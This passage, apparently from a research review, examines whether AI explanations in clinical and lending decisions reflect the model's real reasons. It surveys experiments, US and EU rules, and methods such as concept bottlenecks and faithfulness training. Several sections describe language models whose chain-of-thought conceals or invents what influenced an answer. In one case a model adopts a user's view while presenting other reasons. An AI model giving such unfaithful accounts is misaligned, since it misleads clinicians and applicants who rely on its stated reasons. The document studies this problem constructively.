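Some of that advantage came from better answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right (80 per cent) when the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation, and 15 (75 per cent) with the standard prompt. Radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 about nine times in ten when it was right, and about three times in ten when it was wrong. If the two prompts differed on only one case, the extra right answer would have raised the radiologists' average accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points. The upper figure assumes that no radiologist would have found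 the right diagnosis after a wrong suggestion. The explanation itself would then account for roughly 3 to 6 of the 7.2 points.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step explanations than with the short answer. The researchers also looked only at cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, the radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with step-by-step explanations, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the short answer, and the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. The second comparison is fairer because it keeps the quality of the advice the same, but it has fewer cases and may have missed a real difference.

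The researchers believe that detailed reasoning helped radiologists to notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures give this only limited support:

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
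| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses much more often with step-by-step explanations than with the list, but no more often than with the short answer, which contained very little reasoning to check. They also agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps were faulty, although checking those steps should have made them more doubtful. These comparisons are rough because the cases in each cell differ. "Followed" also means only that the two diagnoses matched, and a radiologist could have reached the right one independently.

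GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a radiologist could have improved her accuracy by copying its answers without reading the explanations. An increase in accuracy is therefore not enough by itself to show that radiologists used the explanations to judge the advice.

Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step format a chain of thought. But in the example they print, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, in its first sentence and then lists the evidence, so the explanation is post hoc. One item of evidence is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contains no laboratory result, only a statement that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue. The researchers did not test whether any of the explanations were faithful, and they acknowledge that other work has found such explanations to be unfaithful.

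### Why the results differ

The tasks gave people different opportunities to check the advice. Radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasons with a written case and the kind of scan they read every day. Lay people had a photograph of a mole but no training in recognizing an irregular border. After reading an explanation that described the border as irregular, they may well have seen an ambiguous edge that way.

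Expertise also matters, though it does not reliably protect people. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which annotations on X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine doctors but not radiologists. Less experienced readers seem to have more to gain or lose from explanations. But biased models still misled the Michigan clinicians, who were qualified and worked in hospitals. They were judging a problem with three plausible causes that often look alike, and a confident prediction of pneumonia in an 80-year-old would not have seemed strange.

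The source of the text may be just as important. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to defend whatever answer the classifier gave, so it argued for melanoma even when there was no case for it. In the radiology study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis. Whenever a step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, the explanation also contained errors, which gave the radiologists something to notice. A model that only defends another system's conclusions might produce fewer errors that readers could notice. The text generator that Kayser and colleagues used fell between these two. It used the same internal representation of the X-ray as the classifier, but it had learned to write from radiologists' reports and received the predicted diagnosis before it began. Its text also increased over-reliance.

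None of these experiments compared self-explanations with text from an outside model on the same cases, so the effect of the explanation's source is still a guess. The studies also differed in how accurate the AI was, how often people saw wrong advice, and how well people performed without the AI, so their three differing results don't really contradict each other. The results do rule out the simple claims that explanations help clinicians catch errors and that explanations always make over-reliance worse.

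### Changing the explanation while keeping the advice

To test whether faithfulness itself affects decisions, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI answers with equally convincing explanations, but only one group's explanations would accurately describe how the model reached its answers. No published trial seems to have done this with clinicians.

The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors behind each recommendation, with a score for each factor and for some pairs of factors. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation, with at least a week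 between stages.

The clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommendation, and 0.89 with both the recommendation and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49, so the explanation may have increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

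For ten cases, He and colleagues made the explanation faulty by shuffling the scores so that each belonged to the wrong factor, and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit of the explanation, which the researchers calculated from both accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into harm. Clinicians with one to three years of experience were particularly susceptible. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can affect a decision even when the recommendation stays the same.

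The shuffled explanations were medically implausible as well as unfaithful, so the experiment does not cleanly test faithfulness. A clinician who read that high blood sugar was a reason for less insulin might have lost confidence in a good dose. The normal explanations may not have been faithful either, because the researchers had adjusted the calculation until the scores agreed with medical knowledge. In one printed example, the calculation had originally given a negative effect to a combination of rising blood sugar and a reduced insulin dose. Doctors considered this wrong, so the researchers added a constraint that made the effect positive. If the dosing model had in fact responded in the way the doctors objected to, the correction made its explanation more plausible but less faithful.

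In their prediction experiments, Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer. A cleaner trial could use a similar swap to give two groups of doctors different but sensible explanations for the same diagnosis. Independent doctors could rate the explanations beforehand so that the researchers could keep only equally convincing pairs. The researchers would then compare how often each group overruled the model when it was wrong. The trial would probably have to be large, because in the prediction experiments other models' explanations contained most of the information that helped observers predict a given model.

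It would also need a series of related patients. In a single case, a false explanation and a true one may lead the doctor to the same decision. The difference is more likely to show when she relies on the explanation to judge the model's answer for the next patient.

### Harm to patients

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. Spitzer and colleagues state that they did not assess the potential harm from incorrect decisions. The dermatology participants had only a photograph, without the medical history or physical examination that a doctor would normally use. In a hospital, a later blood test or a colleague's opinion may correct a wrong first impression. Vignettes also leave out pressures of real work, such as interruptions and a full waiting room, that could make a doctor more likely to accept a convincing explanation.

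Some patients would recover despite a mistaken diagnosis, and others would get the right treatment anyway because doctors often treat more than one possible cause of respiratory failure at once. The 9.1-point loss of accuracy among clinicians who saw biased predictions with heat maps is therefore not an estimate of how many patients would be harmed.

Patients who consult an AI on their own have fewer of these safeguards. Someone who is persuaded that a melanoma is a harmless mole may not make an appointment, so no doctor can correct the error. Columbia DBMI concentrates on patients who do see a doctor but arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis, which the doctor then has to talk them out of. Both are reasonable inferences from the experiment, but the researchers did not observe any consultations or record who would have stayed at home.

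The insulin system has run at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, and clinicians there can click on a recommended dose to see the ten most important reasons for it. To connect an injury with an unfaithful explanation, a hospital would have to know what the screen displayed, whether the doctor read it, and what she would have prescribed without it. It would also have to rerun the same version of the model on altered copies of the patient's record to test whether the displayed reasons were the real ones. If an ordinary incident report records only the dose and the outcome, the hospital cannot tell from it whether the injury came from a misleading explanation, a bad recommendation or the doctor's own mistake.

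## Whether decision-makers are owed the model's real reasons

People disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful. Some think doctors need only good evidence that a model is accurate. Others judge an explanation by what it helps people do. A third group thinks doctors and patients need the model's real reasons.

A well-known pneumonia model is a good test of all three views. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Asthma was a shortcut because it predicted survival in the records without being a medical reason for it.

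Suppose a hospital uses such a model to decide who gets an intensive care bed. A 34-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia and asthma. The model predicts a low risk of death because of her asthma, so she goes to an ordinary ward and doesn't get the treatment that had kept similar patients alive.

### The case for validated accuracy

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They accept such drugs because patients benefit from them.

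Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, although researchers usually had a plausible account of why each one should work. When doctors treat someone unlike the participants in any trial, they often rely on experience they can't fully put into words. On this view, it is odd to hold software to a stricter standard of explanation than doctors.

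Requiring explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque model misses 20 dangerous infections in every 1,000 patients and a readable one misses 30. A hospital that chooses the readable model should have evidence that its explanations prevent at least ten missed infections per 1,000 patients. Amann and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on AI considers explainability useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI. The group expects developers who leave it out to be open in other ways, for example by documenting their data and the system's limitations.

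The comparison with lithium is weaker than it looks, because a randomised trial shows that a drug causes an improvement, while a test on old records shows only that a model's predictions match what happened. The predictions can stop matching when treatment changes. Careful supporters of this view therefore want trials against standard care, approval only for the exact task tested, and regular checks afterwards.

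The pneumonia model would pass any test on old records, because the patients with asthma in those records did survive. Testing it at more hospitals wouldn't help if they all sent such patients to intensive care. Even a trial could miss the problem. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients with pneumonia also have asthma, and 6 of the 300 die when they all get intensive care, but 30 die when the model allocates the beds. If giving those beds to other patients saves 50 of them, the 24 extra deaths among patients with asthma are outweighed, total deaths fall by 26, and the model looks better in the trial. The harm would show up only if someone counted the patients with asthma separately.

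Supporters can fairly reply that the mistake lies in how the hospital used the model. The model predicted who would die under the usual treatment, and the hospital used it to decide who could do without that treatment. But somebody at the hospital has to notice the difference, and the effect of asthma on the score is the best clue. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct this effect. Even then, they could easily have overlooked other groups who had also received extra care, if a low risk for those patients looked medically sensible.

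An accurate model may also fail to improve staff performance. The Copenhagen dispatchers recognise about three quarters of cardiac arrests. In a retrospective study, the software on its own recognised more, sometimes minutes sooner. But in the randomised trial that Amann and colleagues describe, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who received none.

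### Judging an explanation by its use

In their opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their "actionability", or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest having a language model set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also present arguments for different views. Researchers would measure whether doctors were more accurate, worked faster or made fewer harmful overrides with the explanations than without them.

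This approach is appealing because a doctor can check an argument about a patient without knowing where it came from. If the text states that the patient has asthma and that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, she can look up the first claim in the record and the second in a textbook. She can do this whether or not either claim influenced the model, just as a judge can weigh a barrister's argument without asking whether the barrister believes it.

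In the pneumonia case, a balanced argument might well save the patient, because it would list her asthma as a reason for concern and the doctor might then question the low score. A one-sided argument would make the doctor less likely to question it. A language model that had to defend the score could cite her youth and normal blood pressure, much as the text in the skin cancer experiment supported a wrong diagnosis.

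Even the balanced version can mislead the doctor. She reads that asthma is a reason for concern, sees that the score is still low, and could reasonably conclude that the asthma raised the score but other facts outweighed it. In fact, the asthma lowered the score. The argument is sound about the patient, but she has used it to interpret the model, so it also needs to be faithful to how the model produced the score.

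Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. They also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. These positions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the software keeps claims about the patient separate from claims about the model. A section headed "evidence for and against" can be useful without being faithful, but one headed "why the model gave this score" is safe to use only if it is faithful.

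Which explanation is useful also depends on what the doctor wants to do. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists about three explanations of the same prediction from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because of its chart. They valued counterfactuals as a guide to action, but the researchers caution against basing treatment on them without careful constraints.

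The pneumonia model shows why. A faithful counterfactual would be that the woman's risk score would rise if she did not have asthma. This is absurd as a guide to treatment, but it is a valuable warning that the model treats asthma as lowering her risk. Clinicians who judged explanations by how well they suggested a treatment might rate it poorly.

Few developers find out whether their explanations are useful in either sense. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11 per cent relied on feedback from health professionals.

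### What the real reasons make possible

The first argument for faithful reasons is that they can expose a fault in a single case. A doctor who reads "low risk, mainly because of asthma" has good reason to question the prediction, even if this is the first such patient she has seen. Validation needs many similar patients to reveal the same fault. If a shortcut fails for one patient in 1,000, a test on 2,000 records will include about two such failures, which are easily mistaken for chance errors.

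Faithful reasons help the doctor catch an error only if the reason looks odd and the doctor acts on it. The heat maps in the Michigan experiment did not reliably protect clinicians. Amann and colleagues cite evidence that people can be worse at spotting errors in a simple, transparent model, possibly because they have too much information to process. They also warn that vendors can write explanations that are accurate but leave out the awkward part, a practice known as "fairwashing".

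The second argument is that people need the real reasons to contest a decision. Suppose the hospital tells the woman that she did not get an intensive care bed because her oxygen level was good. She might ask for another measurement, but the model could rate her as low risk again whatever the result. If the hospital tells her that the model treated her asthma as lowering her risk, she or her doctor can object that asthma raises it, whereas an overall accuracy figure gives her nothing specific to dispute.

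But a second doctor can examine a patient without looking at the score, and if that doctor finds that she needs intensive care, nobody has to establish why the model disagreed. Someone who has been refused a loan has no such remedy, because no examination can show whether she would have repaid it. Her best chance of changing the lender's mind is to show that its reasons were mistaken, so a false reason harms her more than it harms the patient. This is probably the best justification for stricter rules on reasons in lending than in medicine, even though medical errors can be worse.

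The third argument is that responsibility for a decision depends partly on what reasons the doctor was shown. If the screen showed that asthma had lowered the predicted risk and the doctor ignored it, she deserves some of the blame. If it showed a false reason that any competent doctor would have accepted, most of the blame belongs to whoever built or chose the software. If it showed no reason, the hospital is responsible for its decision to rely on the model's test results.

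An institution can therefore accept responsibility even without explanations. Often, though, the person using the system remains responsible. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher is always in charge and may disregard any alert, although the system gives neither its reasons nor its level of confidence. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for judging advice when they have so little to judge it by.

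These arguments don't show that every accurate model needs an explanation. A hospital can honestly tell its doctors that a model comes with no explanation and was wrong in 4 per cent of tests. The arguments are much stronger against presenting an unchecked explanation as the model's real reasons, because the doctor may then catch fewer errors and take the blame for more of them.

### US rules for clinical software

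In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Congress made an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for some software that supports health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exception. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

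- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing her judgement.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes X-ray classifiers, with or without heat maps. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce every requirement against all such products.

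The fourth condition matters most here. In it, "basis" could mean either the evidence for the recommendation, which a doctor can assess for herself, or whatever led the software to produce it. The FDA mostly means the evidence. It recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether they apply to her patients. The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient.

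The agency adds that it is helpful for a professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is closer to the second meaning. Its example is a program that matches the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline. For such a program, as for MYCIN, the criteria are both the medical justification for the answer and the actual procedure for reaching it. A language model, however, could cite the right guideline and match the patient to it convincingly, but have reached its answer in some other way.

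The FDA does not ask developers to test whether the information is true of the model. It notes that they may sometimes need usability testing, which shows whether doctors can understand and use the information. The fourth condition therefore calls for disclosure and usefulness, not faithfulness. The FDA also describes the guidance as non-binding, and developers may meet the legal condition in another way.

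In our example, the developer could follow these recommendations without telling the doctor that asthma lowered the score. She would learn that asthma was one of the inputs and that the model had done well in tests.

The model would probably not qualify for the exception anyway. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and because urgency makes automation bias worse. For instance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would still oversee the same program if the predictions covered the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language that disqualified urgent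 uses under the third condition and put more weight on urgency under the fourth.

The law allows software whose basis doctors can't review, but treats it as a device, which the FDA oversees. If doctors can review the basis, the product may be exempt from that oversight, which leaves the doctor's own judgement as the main check on it. This arrangement makes sense if doctors can detect bad advice by reading the stated basis. The experiments with written explanations give reason to doubt that they reliably can, especially when the text is fluent and medically accurate.

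McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's account of the FDA guidance published on 6 January, concludes that the changes let more technologies reach the market without prior FDA review. For example, the agency will no longer object to software merely because it offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The government can still regulate a product as a device if it finds, after notice and comment, that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. But the guidance does not provide for routine checks on whether the stated basis for a recommendation matches what the model did.

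### US rules for refusing credit

Lenders have a much more direct duty to give their real reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

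Under this rule, a lender may not replace an odd reason with a more plausible one. According to the regulation's Appendix C, in a copy on CustomsMobile, a lender whose real reason is missing from the sample form may not simply tick the closest one. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who received the second reason might collect references from finance companies, which this lender would ignore.

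A lender still need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. By this standard, a notice to the pneumonia patient could contain only the word "asthma", and that would tell her doctor more than a well-written paragraph about oxygen levels.

The rules are also less exact than "actually" suggests. The CFPB accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. With invented scores, the two methods can disagree:

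| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls 8 points short on income and 10 on residence, so residence comes first. Compared with all applicants, she falls 15 points short on income and 12 on residence, so income comes first. The lender could report both factors, but if there were a dozen and room for only four, the choice of method could decide which reasons she sees. The reasons SHAP ranks highest can likewise depend on the choice of reference patient.

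These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on length of residence, and there may be no single correct way to work out how much each contributed to a refusal. Lenders are allowed to use other methods that produce substantially similar results, but without separate points it is unclear what those results should be similar to. A lender clearly could not safely have a language model both refuse an application and write the notice. If the model left out a principal reason, as models often leave out hints in cue tests, the notice would break the rule even if it sounded reasonable.

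Regulation B covers human decisions too. The stated reasons must relate to the factors in the record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If a lender combines a score with human review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. This last rule would be useful in hospitals, whose records often don't distinguish the software's reasons from the doctor's.

Enforcement has become weaker. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms. In a second circular, CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI could rely on the sample reasons when these did not accurately identify the real ones. CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). CFPB (2025) called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents during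 its review.

The duty to give accurate reasons did not depend on those circulars, and it remains in the official interpretation and Appendix C. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the CFPB's notice did not criticise any particular interpretation. The NCLC also reports that the CFPB is reducing its own enforcement and leaving most of it to others. That is a serious gap, because an applicant sees only the lender's notice and can't rerun the lender's model with a longer period of residence to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

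### European rules

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which often include clinical ones. Haas and colleagues describe these duties as meant to help users interpret a system's output correctly and intervene when necessary. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and use its output appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations. Like the FDA's requirements, these mainly concern disclosure and usefulness, and a developer could probably meet them without showing that each explanation is faithful.

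Article 86 lets someone whom a decision significantly harms ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain uses, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The pneumonia patient might therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient with a misread X-ray would lack. Even so, the hospital has to explain its own decision, and it might do that by giving the doctor's reasons and stating that she consulted a risk score. It is unclear whether the hospital would also have to reveal how asthma affected the score.

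An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. For now, a hospital can't count on Article 13 to get better explanations from a developer.

The EU's Court of Justice has gone further under existing data protection law. Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be.

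This comes close to requiring a faithful counterfactual, which a company can produce by changing the data and running its system again. The judgment also provides for a limited outside check. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. But the right applies to automated decisions, so it may not help a patient whose doctor considers the model's score and then decides for herself.

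## How explanations can be made more faithful

The most reliable way to get a faithful explanation is to have the model compute its answer from the explanation. A developer who starts with an opaque model can change its prompts or train it to describe itself better, but its answers can still depend on factors that its explanations leave out.

### Models that decide from readable steps

The Wells score, which doctors use to judge whether a patient has a clot in the lung, gives 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery, and 3 for the doctor's own judgment that a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. It has four other items, and a total above 4 means a clot is likely. A patient with a pulse of 110 who had a hip operation last week scores 3. If his doctor also judges a clot at least as likely as any other diagnosis, he scores 6. The sum is the entire calculation, so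 any reader can see that the doctor's judgment decided the result. Language models often leave factors that influenced their answers out of their explanations.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that an explanation of an opaque model is sometimes wrong unless it always matches the model, and then it could replace the model. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, finding that the difference is often small when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

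The first argument works well against methods like LIME, which approximate the opaque model with a simpler one. It is weaker against an explanation of a single decision, which can be true without reproducing what the model does for everyone else. A hospital can check the second argument by building both kinds of model. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, and the pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could read and correct.

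Unlike a scoring rule, a concept bottleneck model can work from a scan. It has two stages. A neural network first predicts a fixed list of named findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space in a knee X-ray. A second, usually simpler model then computes the diagnosis from those findings and never receives the image. If a radiologist sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur, she can correct the entry and the second model recalculates the diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, and such corrections improved it further. The main drawback is that experts have to label every finding in the training images. Accuracy also suffers if the list omits something that the diagnosis depends on.

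The findings can carry information beyond what their names describe, a fault known as leakage. It happens because the first stage usually passes on probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives fluid in the lungs a probability of 0.93 when the X-ray comes from a portable scanner and 0.88 when it doesn't. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for sicker patients, so the second stage learns to predict a high risk of death when the probability is above 0.90. A doctor could then see "fluid: present" for two patients but a high risk for one and a low risk for the other, because of a difference in scanners that isn't listed among the findings.

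Training both stages together encourages leakage, because it rewards anything that improves the final answer. Developers can train the stages separately or pass on only a yes or no for each finding. Passing on only yes or no would prevent the scanner trick, but it discards genuine uncertainty. Ten yes-or-no findings still have 1,024 possible combinations, some of which could encode other information. Developers can check for leakage by having a radiologist enter the findings by hand. If the second stage does much worse with the radiologist's correct findings than with the network's own, the network's values were probably carrying extra information.

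Even without leakage, the explanation covers only the second stage. The network may have reported fluid because it detected a drainage tube.

A language model can also fill in the items of the Wells score and leave a separate program to add them up. In experiments by Somov and colleagues, the same division of work nearly closed the gap between consistency before and after edits. The smallest models still had trouble passing the entries to the program, and one with 2 billion parameters kept a gap of 26 percentage points when grading chemistry answers.

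### Prompts and examples

A hospital that buys a finished language model can still choose how to prompt it. *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, by McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), tested several ways of prompting three models on MedQA and BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. They scored faithfulness with Matton and colleagues' measure, the correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it. The table gives the MedQA scores, with accuracy in brackets.

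| | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 0.17 (92%) | 0.22 (78%) | 0.29 (44%) |
| Three examples | 0.21 (94%) | 0.15 (74%) | 0.14 (44%) |
| Ten examples | 0.21 (92%) | 0.15 (68%) | 0.28 (50%) |
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.06 (79%) | 0.15 (70%) | 0.42 (41%) |
| Reasoning first, answer in a second prompt | 0.13 (84%) | 0.09 (71%) | 0.20 (50%) |
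| Key facts masked | 0.18 (86%) | 0.12 (61%) | 0.25 (45%) |

With only 20 test questions in each set, the MedQA figures are too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that prompts and examples strongly affect faithfulness. For GPT-4.1-mini without examples, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.11 to 0.47, and for each of the three models, the intervals for all six arrangements overlap. The largest change on BBQ was GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 0.61 without examples to 0.25 when it reasoned first and answered in a second prompt, but those intervals overlap too.

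McMillan and colleagues also report that less accurate models gave more faithful explanations. That holds in the first row of the table but not in the second, where the most accurate model has the highest score. Three models are too few to conclude much from either pattern.

The effect on accuracy deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The two prompts that separated the answer from the explanation also contained three examples, so they should be compared with the second row. On that comparison, having GPT-4.1-mini answer before explaining reduced its accuracy from 94 to 79 per cent, or three more wrong answers in every 20 questions.

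The masked version is the most interesting design because it resembles a bottleneck. The model sees the case with its key facts replaced by labels such as "[Location]", chooses which facts to reveal, and answers using only those. A doctor could be certain that the model had not used the hidden facts, which is a stronger guarantee than any written explanation provides. But the written explanations did not become clearly more faithful, and the larger Llama model was 13 points less accurate with masking than with three examples.

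The researchers also compared the Llama models with versions that had not been further trained to follow instructions and human preferences. This training appeared to raise the MedQA score from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one, though the intervals again overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that the versions without it wrote long, confusing explanations and easily changed their answers when the question changed, so the measure may have reflected poor instruction-following.

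Stronger instructions can also backfire. Somov and colleagues told models that someone might have edited the intermediate steps, and that the edited steps took priority over everything else. For Qwen 3 8B, the share of outputs that passed both of the study's consistency checks rose from 52 to 63 per cent on chemistry grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking, where accuracy also fell from 63 to 39 per cent. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt which improves explanations for one task will do so for another.

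### Training a model to explain itself

Training has improved the faithfulness of explanations much more than prompting has. These gains usually carry over to new questions of the same kind, but much less reliably to new kinds of influence.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The trained copy got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, and the untrained model 8.9 per cent. Some of that improvement may come from learning the required format. A better comparison is with Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 58.1 per cent after being trained to explain Qwen. This suggests that the copy had some access to information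 about Qwen that an outside model lacked.

The model being explained stayed fixed, so strictly speaking one model was explaining another. Li and colleagues also trained a separate explainer for each type of question about the model, so their results don't show that an explainer trained on hints could report the influence of a referral letter. A hospital that already suspects a particular cue can delete it and run the original model again. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings an explainer's descriptions always need checking against more rigorous methods.

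Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used removal tests to create training examples. They blacked out each word of a text in turn, found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. For an older model with 13 billion parameters, training raised the share of one-word explanations that passed a removal test on social media posts from 14 to 26 per cent. The share also rose by 7 and 4 percentage points on two tasks that the training had not covered. When the model itself had to black out the word, or rewrite the text to change the answer, training on one task did not reliably help with the others.

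The pass rate of 26 per cent is close to that of the explanations the researchers had constructed, which passed only about 30 per cent of the time. Apparently, no single word decided the answer in most texts. Training a model to pass a removal test can't overcome this redundancy, which makes the test hard to pass.

The result most relevant to medicine comes from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They turned the prediction test into a training method:

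1. Add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and record the model's answer with and without it.
2. Have a second model read the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, then predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, for example to state that the cue influenced it, until the second model predicts correctly.
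4. Train the model to produce the successful versions and avoid the failed ones.

The method penalises the model for reasoning that conceals or invents a cue's influence, but not for following the cue. In one example, the model had to judge whether it was unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, after the user had suggested that it was fine. Before training, the model agreed with the user. Its reasoning mentioned the user's view but called the act minor instead of saying that the view had affected the answer. After training, the model still agreed, but its reasoning first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong and then said that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

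Hase and Potts scored the second model's predictions with the formula

G = √(recall × specificity)

The score is the geometric mean of recall, the share of influenced answers that the observer detects, and specificity, the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. An observer who never suspects a cue scores 0, however rare the cues are. After training on general-knowledge questions, none of them from MedQA, the MedQA score for a small open model from OpenAI rose from 0.247 to 0.718. This is a large improvement, but if the observer raised no false alarms, a score of 0.718 would mean a recall of 0.718 squared, or about 0.52, and the observer would miss 48 per cent of the influenced answers.

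Training usually lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and a small version of the experiment cost about $6 in computing. In a test on a larger model, training raised the score by 36 points, compared with 11 points from describing the evaluation in the prompt. The designers had to set the rewards carefully, because too large a reward for disclosing a cue's influence could teach the model to follow cues more often.

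Training hardly helped when a cue counted against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, while the score for cues that favoured an answer rose from 34 to 72 per cent. Medical records contain many remarks such as "clot unlikely", so a clinical model would need separate tests on such cues.

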